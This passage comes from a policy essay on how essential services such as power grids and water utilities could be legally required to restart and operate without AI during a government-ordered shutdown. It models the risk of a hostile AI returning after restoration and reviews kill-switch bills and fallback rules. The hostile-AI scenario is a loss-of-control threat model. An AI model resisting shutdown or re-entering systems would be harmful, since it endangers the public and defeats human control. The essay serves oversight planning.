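Even without an attacker, restoration planning involves a trade-off between speed and reliability, as *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* notes. A hostile AI makes both delay and haste more dangerous. Each day without power endangers people who depend on medical equipment, clean water and refrigerated medicine, but restarting computers before checking them increases the chance that the AI returns and the authorities have to shut everything down again.

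In a simple model of the decision, each day without power does one unit of harm. With no checks, the AI has a 40 percent chance of returning, and each day of checking halves that chance. The expected harm is the number of days waited plus the chance of a return multiplied by the harm the AI would then do.

| Days of checking | Chance of a return | Expected harm if a return does 30 units | Expected harm if a return does 300 units |
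|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 12 | 120 |
| 1 | 20% | 7 | 61 |
| 3 | 5% | 4.5 | 18 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 0.04% | 10 | 10.1 |

The best wait is three days if a return does 30 units of harm and only six days if it does 300, because the checks work so well.

Poor checks change the answer much more. Suppose each day of checking removes only a twentieth of the remaining risk. If a return does 30 units of harm, the first day of waiting does one unit of harm and prevents 0.6, so it is better not to wait. If a return does 300 units of harm, the best wait is about 35 days, and the chance of a return after that is still nearly 7 percent. Better ways of inspecting equipment would therefore save more lives than a general instruction to be quick or careful.

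Nobody knows the real values, and the harm would rise above one unit a day as backup fuel ran out. In *Weathering the Storm*, a study of how the US grid could survive a Chinese attack, Stockton (2026) reports that some water systems store enough diesel for seven to nine days, while many other facilities have enough for only a few. Fuel trucks could not supply everyone at once. A six-day wait could be tolerable for the first three days and deadly after that.

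Officials can ease the dilemma by restoring some things sooner than others. A water pump with manual controls can have power long before anyone is sure that a data centre is safe to restart. Gruetzemacher allows recovery to begin while a hostile system is contained but not yet removed. If the authorities had cut the power to contain it, they could disable the networks instead and then restore the power, so that people would have lights and water while the search continued.

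### Separate islands with the networks down

Cautious operators could go further and leave the grid in separate islands, with no data links between them. Some utilities already expect to keep islands apart if SCADA is unavailable. If the AI is hostile, separation would also limit the damage from an infection that operators missed.

If one missed alteration among the 60 altered substations is enough to bring down everything connected to it, the whole grid has about a 5 percent chance of staying up when operators join it together. If they instead divide it into six islands with ten altered substations each, every island has about a 60 percent chance, so on average between three and four of the six keep their power.

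Stockton proposes splitting the American grid into large, planned islands if a wartime blackout is about to spread, but says this would not stop malicious software from moving between utilities. Operators would have to cut the data links as well as the power lines between islands, and coordinate by voice on phones or radios that do not rely on the disabled networks.

The islands would also be fragile. The 2003 blackout broke the north-eastern grid into many accidental islands, and most collapsed within minutes because generation didn't match demand. Two large ones survived, mostly by luck, one in New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces and the other in western New York. Planned islands should do better, but each would still depend on its own reserves.

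Some regions don't have enough power plants to supply themselves if the grid is split into islands. An island with 800 megawatts of generation and 1,000 megawatts of demand would have to cut off a fifth of its demand at all times. If the cuts rotated equally among customers, each would lose power for almost five hours a day. Stockton expects many customers in California and a few other regions to lose power, and considers it nearly certain that separation would cause deaths. He therefore wants the law to protect grid operators from liability.

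Operators Stockton interviewed disliked the idea of splitting the grid into islands, because utilities normally survive trouble by helping one another. In 1965 Long Island's utility cut itself off from New York City to save its own grid. It blacked out anyway, and the city lost the power Long Island had been sending. Islands make most sense after a total blackout, when there is no working grid left to break up.

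Leaving the networks down would also do harm. A hospital might have electricity but no access to patient records on a distant server, and a shop might have lights but no way to take cards or order food. Stockton cites an estimate by the former head of ERCOT that a total blackout in Texas in February 2021 could have lasted weeks, even with no attacker. If the grid stayed split into islands and the networks stayed disconnected for that long, broken supply chains could do as much harm as the loss of electricity.

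Operators would eventually have to join the islands. They could join two at a time and watch for a day before the next connection. Joining six islands this way would take five days. A day might be long enough to reveal crude sabotage, but a patient opponent could wait until the last connection to act.

The fourth premise is therefore least reliable in the emergency where the reason for switching AI off is strongest. A restart plan can avoid depending on that premise only if staff can check the grid independently, keep suspect computers disconnected and restore essential services before the search for the AI is complete. EOP-005-3 does not require any of these abilities.

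## What a legal duty to restart without AI would have to say

The argument's fifth premise is that lawmakers can write a duty to restart without AI for other sectors, and that those sectors can enforce it and pay for it. Nobody seems to have written the whole duty, but recent proposals contain parts of it. Older rules also require ships' crews and nuclear plants to prepare to work without something they normally rely on.

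### Two partial drafts

The Effective Altruism Forum post on human fallback proposes that an institution should be able to run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, in any given week. It applies this standard to a petrochemical plant.

The plant would set triggers for switching its AI off or reducing it to an adviser. These would include missing sensor data, unstable control, a pressure or temperature close to the point where safety systems trip, and an operator's sense that something is wrong. The operator at the console could declare an AI emergency without waiting for a specialist, and the shift supervisor would decide how long the AI stayed off. Security staff could investigate but could not veto urgent safety decisions.

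The plant would also set a time limit for reaching safe manual control, such as 30 minutes, and use drills to test whether it could meet it. After a switch to manual control, the AI would return in stages. Engineers would first find the cause of the problem, and then the AI would give advice for a while as people kept running the unit. Managers would use this period to check whether staff could still disagree with the AI and be right.

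This design is practical, but there is little evidence for it. The post illustrates it with an imagined exercise in which staff expect to stabilize a distillation column within 15 to 30 minutes but need considerably longer. A chemical plant's safety systems can also stop it within seconds, and it can stay stopped. Most essential services don't have that option, since a city, for example, can't do without water for three days. The triggers also deal with one plant's AI going wrong, while a government order could apply to every plant at once, including those whose AI was working perfectly.

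In January 2026, PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, proposed a legal clause to a parliamentary committee as an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would require operators of essential services to identify their essential functions and be able to run them in a "degraded mode" if an AI system became unavailable. They would also have to be able to disable or isolate the AI, test both abilities periodically and report the results to their regulator. The clause covers "autonomous or adaptive" systems based on machine learning, but not traditional programmed controls.

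PauseAI UK mainly argues that a company that can't provide its service without a compromised AI system is tempted to keep the system running, because switching it off causes immediate, visible harm. Gruetzemacher makes a similar claim about national leaders. The bill would let a minister order a company to disable equipment for reasons of national security, but PauseAI UK points out that it doesn't require the company to be able to obey, or to keep its service going afterwards.

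The proposed clause leaves the hardest numbers to later regulations: how much service the degraded mode must provide, how long it must last and how often "periodically" is. If those regulations were as vague as the clause, a company could comply by testing for an hour every ten years.

### What the US bills require

Congress has focused on the power to stop AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so. An article that Lieu's office republished lists possible triggers, including loss of control, at least ten deaths, or damage of at least $100 million. Disobeying an order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's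 Hardware in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

A developer could therefore obey promptly and pay nothing while its customers' services failed. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about continuity for businesses that use frontier models.

Three broader bills were under discussion at the start of December 2026: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also introduce safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties for developers, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs' office (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).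 None of the bills appears to require hospitals, power companies or waterworks to show that they can operate without AI.

The bills give some idea of how long a shutdown might last. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model for 45 days with a provisional order and for 90 days with a renewable final order (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The provisional order alone could last 15 times as long as the forum post's 72 hours. It would apply to one developer's model, so some customers could switch to a competitor, but they would need a way to work until then.

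A duty to restart without AI could also take effect too late. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months. If Congress added a duty on operators to that slower group, the government could order a shutdown long before operators had to be ready for one.

Senator Mark Warner's bill comes closer to placing a duty on operators. It would make CISA update the cybersecurity plans for all 16 of the country's critical infrastructure sectors within a year and reassess them every two years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Warner proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* (2026). But the duty would still fall on the agency, and the bill addresses the danger that AI will help attackers rather than the danger of losing AI.

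State and European rules deal more with supervising AI than with doing without it. California's SB 833 would require people to monitor AI that state agencies use to run critical infrastructure and, with some exceptions, to approve its proposed actions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833 (McNerney)* (2025). Approving an AI system's plans every day may not prepare a person to write one.

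The European Union has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), private operators' systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private waterworks could therefore install an AI system in November 2027 and remain exempt for years.

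### Working without steering, power or a network

SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, requires a ship's crew to practise emergency steering at least once every three months. During the drill, someone controls the rudder from the steering gear compartment, on orders from the bridge. The crew also practises communication between the compartment and the bridge and, where the ship has an alternative power supply, its use. The crew records the date and details of each drill.

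A ship must hold an emergency steering drill at least every three months, which makes 12 in the three years in which a black-start unit needs one test. The drill carries little risk because the crew can return to normal steering if something goes wrong. Inspectors in a foreign port can check a ship's records and detain it if they find it unsafe, so enforcement doesn't depend on a worldwide regulator.

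The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's station blackout rule, adopted in 1988, covers the loss of all alternating current from both the grid and a nuclear plant's emergency generators, which nobody would cause on purpose in a working reactor. Each plant must show that it can keep its reactor cool during such a blackout for a set time, which depends on how many emergency generators it has, how reliable they are, how often the plant is likely to lose grid power and how long that power would take to return. For most plants, the required time came to four or eight hours.

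The proof is mostly analysis, but a plant can skip the analysis if it has a suitable extra power source and shows in a test that the source is available within ten minutes. Lawmakers could offer a similar exemption to companies that use AI. For example, a grid operator that demonstrates a quick switch to its old forecasting program would not have to write a study of how it would cope without a forecast.

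The rule's weak point was its assumption about how long a blackout would last. In March 2011 an earthquake cut Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and a tsunami disabled most of its emergency generators. Some of the reactors had no normal power supply for more than a week. The US regulator then ordered American plants to prepare to keep their reactors cool indefinitely, using portable pumps and generators and eventually equipment brought in from off-site. A 72-hour AI rule could also be too short.

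Since 1 July 2026, people in Sweden have been able to buy food, medicine and fuel with most bank cards even when a shop loses its data connection, as the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, announced in *Offline card payments* (2026). The customer inserts a physical card and enters a PIN, and the card's chip approves the purchase. The terminal stores the payment and sends it when the connection returns.

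Banks can't make their usual checks on offline card payments, so the system relies on fixed limits. Shops can accept each purchase at the bank's risk up to a limit of at least 2,000 kronor, according to the Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025). Each card also has a total limit, which should cover a household's essential purchases for a week. Banks accept some losses on offline payments, but the limits cap them. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud could use the same kind of limits during an AI shutdown, without hiring people to do the AI's work.

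The Swedish system rests on an agreement about what each party "shall strive to" do, so it isn't strictly a mandate. The Riksbank's own rules cover some of the participants, "but far from all", its governor said in *Offline card payments should be possible no later than 1 July 2026* (2025). Even so, the system took less than two years to go from the first meetings to launch. By then seven banks, Visa, Mastercard and the main grocery and pharmacy chains had joined. It has been running for only five months, which is too short to know how it would cope with a week-long failure.

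The United States considered manual controls for its energy system but did not require them. Congress passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in December 2019 as part of its annual defence bill. The act set up a two-year programme for national laboratories and volunteer companies to find weaknesses and study ways to isolate critical equipment, including by using analogue devices and manual controls. Its sponsors had been impressed by how manual equipment limited the damage from the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

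The main outcome was a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", which the Department of Energy published in June 2022. It encourages engineers to design equipment so that a cyberattack cannot cause the worst physical damage. The strategy may well lead to better equipment, but it does not require any company to keep manual switches. The Norwegian rule that protected Norsk Hydro's power plants in 2019, by contrast, was binding.

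### The duty clause by clause

The table compares the main requirements of EOP-005-3 with a draft AI-off restart duty. The draft takes its quarterly tests from SOLAS and its 45 days from the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders. Lawmakers might reasonably choose other numbers.

| Clause | EOP-005-3 | AI-off restart duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Transmission operators, operators of black-start units, and other companies with a role in the plan | Operators of essential services above a certain size, and suppliers with a role in the plan |
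| What must be off | No counterpart | Language models and agents wherever they run, and other trained models outside the operator's control |
| Plan | Units, cranking paths, voltage and frequency limits, and procedures for joining islands | Each AI system and its replacement, the order of restart, and the limits of safe operation |
| Minimum service | No counterpart | A stated level of service for 45 days |
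| Sites and staff | Black-start units, by name, location, type and capacity | Sites that can start without AI, and at least four qualified people for each round-the-clock position |
| Tests | Each unit every three years, and the whole plan every five, by simulation if the company prefers | Each site every three months, with a restart and two days of operation; the whole service every year; another test after any significant software change |
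| Approval | The reliability coordinator, within 30 days | The sector's regulator, after a check for suppliers that several plans share |
| Reports | Loss of a unit's capability within 24 hours; test results on request | Loss of a site's capability within 24 hours; all test results, including failures |
| Failure | Penalties for missing plans, tests or records | A deadline for repairs and a new test, with limits on operation until then; penalties for hiding a failure |
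| Return of AI | No counterpart | In stages, after the order ends and staff have checked the system |

A legal duty to restart without AI would have to specify which AI is off, whereas the grid rule doesn't have to define a blackout. The duty would also have to address the AI's return, because the AI being restored may have caused the emergency. The grid rule can leave out the return of outside power because everybody wants it back as soon as possible.

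Nothing about electricity prevents a regulator from setting the missing minimum level of service, and Great Britain has set one. A duty to restart without AI needs a minimum even more, because a company could otherwise write and fully carry out a plan that kept its lights on and its phones answered but provided almost no service.

### A city water utility

An imaginary utility supplies 500,000 people with 100 million litres of water a day. It takes the water from a river, cleans it at two treatment works and pumps it up to reservoirs, from which it flows down to customers. The utility uses AI to forecast demand, to run its pumps when electricity is cheap and to sort alarms. AI also recommends the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together so that filters can catch it.

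The plan would list these four uses and a replacement for each. Staff could use last week's demand as a forecast and switch the pumps on and off at fixed reservoir levels. Sorting alarms would take an extra person in the control room. To choose the coagulant dose, staff at each works could do a jar test, in which they add different doses to jars of river water, stir them, let them settle and compare the results. The test takes about an hour, which is quick enough when the river is steady. After heavy rain the river can change faster than staff can test it, so the utility would need to hold some drills in bad weather.

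The amount of water in the reservoirs determines how quickly staff must restart treatment. Full reservoirs hold 60 million litres. The utility keeps 20 million of that for fighting fires, and the other 40 million would last 9.6 hours at average demand. But the AI may let the reservoirs fall to 30 million litres by late evening while it waits for cheap electricity at night. Only 10 million litres would then be available, and staff would have 2.4 hours to restart treatment. The way the AI runs the pumps beforehand can therefore make the restart harder.

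In a fair test, staff would disconnect the AI for two days every three months. Late on the first evening, they would stop one treatment works and restart it by hand while the other kept running. On the second evening, they would do the same at the other works.

Suppose the restart takes five hours. The draft duty would require the utility to keep at least 41 million litres in its reservoirs until it passed a new test, since five hours of demand is about 21 million litres and the fire reserve is another 20 million. The duty uses this requirement instead of a fine because a fine would not make customers any safer. The utility would also pay more for electricity until it passed, which would give it a reason to fix the problem.

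The utility needs three extra people on duty at all times, one at each works and one in the control room. Each position takes four people to fill, so the utility needs 12 in total. If two of the 12 resigned, or if the licence for a replacement program expired, the utility would have 24 hours to tell the regulator.

Some of the grid wording has no counterpart in a water utility. Water has no frequency to maintain, and staff can join two districts by opening a valve, without synchronizing them. The utility also has no internal cranking path, because one pumping station doesn't start another. They all need electricity, and its return depends on someone else's restoration plan.

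A water utility would mainly have to keep pressure, clarity and chlorine within limits, rather than voltage and frequency. Refilling empty pipes too fast can burst them, and dirty water may leak in while the pressure is low. The plan would have to specify how fast to refill each district and when to tell people to boil their water. After restoring supply, the utility still has to show that the tap water is safe, whereas a grid operator has usually finished once a street has power again.

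### Who would approve and enforce it

The approval clause is the hardest to apply to the water utility. US law already requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to automated systems, and to have an emergency response plan. They review both every five years and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have. The EPA doesn't approve the plans, and nobody has the reliability coordinator's job of checking whether one utility's plan conflicts with another's.

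In March 2023 the EPA told states to examine cybersecurity during their routine inspections of water systems. Three states sued, with support from two water industry associations. A court suspended the policy in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. An agency that tried to create a duty to restart without AI by reinterpreting an old law might well face similar resistance.

Yet the power industry also lacked an enforceable system until Congress created one in 2005. In 2024 Rep. Rick Crawford introduced a bill to create an organization like NERC that would write cybersecurity rules for the water industry, subject to EPA approval. A duty to restart without AI would fit within that organization's work.

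The number of water systems would still be a problem. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, compared with the 176 transmission operators that FERC counted. If reviewing one plan took 20 hours, reviewing all of them would take a million hours, or a year's work for 500 people. If the duty covered only the roughly 450 systems that serve more than 100,000 people, the reviews would take 9,000 hours, and five people could do them in a year. This would leave out small towns, but many of them probably use little AI and still have staff who run their pumps by hand.

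Not every sector needs a new body. A central bank can lead the work on payments, and a nuclear regulator can make readiness a condition of a plant's licence. But no single body would coordinate plans that conflict across sectors.

### What it costs to keep an unused ability

Companies required to keep their old methods usable lose some of the money that AI saves them. Generators with black-start contracts can recover their costs through transmission charges, and a water utility could recover its costs through water bills. The increase in bills would depend mainly on whether the extra staff needed to maintain those methods also do other work.

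If the utility's 12 people normally work elsewhere in the company, each needs one 12-hour practice shift every three months. The two-day test provides exactly those 12 shifts, because three positions must be staffed for 48 hours. That adds up to 576 hours a year, or about $35,000 at $60 an hour. With another $50,000 for the old forecasting software, the duty would cost each resident about 17 cents a year. If the utility instead had to employ 12 more people full time, it would cost each resident about $3 a year.

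Whether this is good value depends on how likely a shutdown is. Suppose a shutdown would leave an unprepared utility's customers without safe water for five days, each day would do $100 of harm per person, and preparation would prevent all of it. At 17 cents a year, the duty pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a shutdown is more than about 1 in 3,000. At $3, the chance has to be more than about 1 in 170. Nobody knows the real chance, but any estimate should include ordinary failures, such as a supplier going bankrupt or a bad software update, as well as government orders.

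A reader of the forum post asked for a cost-benefit analysis of AI-off drills in different sectors, and the author agreed that it would be a useful next step. The results would probably vary a great deal. A bank may have to do little more than set payment limits. A hospital that has replaced a team of specialists with AI might have to keep several highly paid people in practice at work the AI now does. This could cancel most of the savings, and patients could lose out if the hospital gave up a good tool as a result. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by letting the hospital postpone the work during a shutdown if the work can safely wait.

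### Passing on paper

A company could also comply without becoming much more resilient. Under PauseAI UK's clause, each operator would identify its own essential functions. A water utility could define its essential function as sending water into the pipes, and pass a test even if brown water reached its customers. The law would therefore have to define the water safety and pressure required at the tap, and leave only the methods to the company.

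Regulators also need numbers from the tests, and the forum post suggests three: the time taken to reach safe manual control, the error rate without AI, and the share of staff who have taken part in a drill. If every drill record at the water utility listed only the same three names, an inspector would know that the other nine people had never practised.

Operators are more likely to report test results honestly if a failed test doesn't automatically bring a fine. An operator who expects to be punished for a five-hour restart has a reason to choose an easy night for the test or stop timing before the restart is finished. The draft duty therefore penalizes companies for skipping tests or hiding results. Some would still cheat, and an inspector who chose the night and watched from the control room would catch most of them, but visiting 450 utilities once a year would take more staff than reading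 their plans.

### When the suppliers fail

The utility could do everything right and still run out of chlorine if its supplier fails. Suppose it depends on a chemical supplier, a laboratory, a power company and a telephone company. If the utility and these four organizations each have a 90 percent chance of working without AI, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five work is 59 percent.

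The utility can improve these odds on its own by depending on fewer suppliers. If it stores enough chemicals for the whole shutdown and can do the essential laboratory tests itself, it depends only on the power and telephone companies, and its chance rises to 73 percent. It can't control those two companies, but if an AI-off duty raised each one's chance to 98 percent, the utility's would reach 86 percent. Power and telephone companies should therefore be among the first to have the duty, since almost every other plan relies on them.

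PauseAI UK wants regulators to impose security measures on critical suppliers and require them to report incidents and disclose their own dependencies. This would help regulators find a model or data centre that many services share, but it would not require suppliers to be able to work without it. Large customers could partly fill this gap by following CISA's advice on contracts, but a small utility has little power to dictate terms to a chemical company.

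The Swedish agreement avoided this problem by including nearly the whole chain, from the banks that issue the cards to the shops that accept them. That was possible because a card payment involves only a few kinds of company. Supplying chlorine involves a factory, the salt and electricity it uses, and delivery drivers, and each of those has suppliers too. A law can't cover them all, and a sensible place to stop is where stocks will outlast the shutdown. If the utility has 30 days of chlorine in its tanks and the order lasts 45 days, it needs either a supplier that can make one delivery without AI or tanks that are 50% larger.
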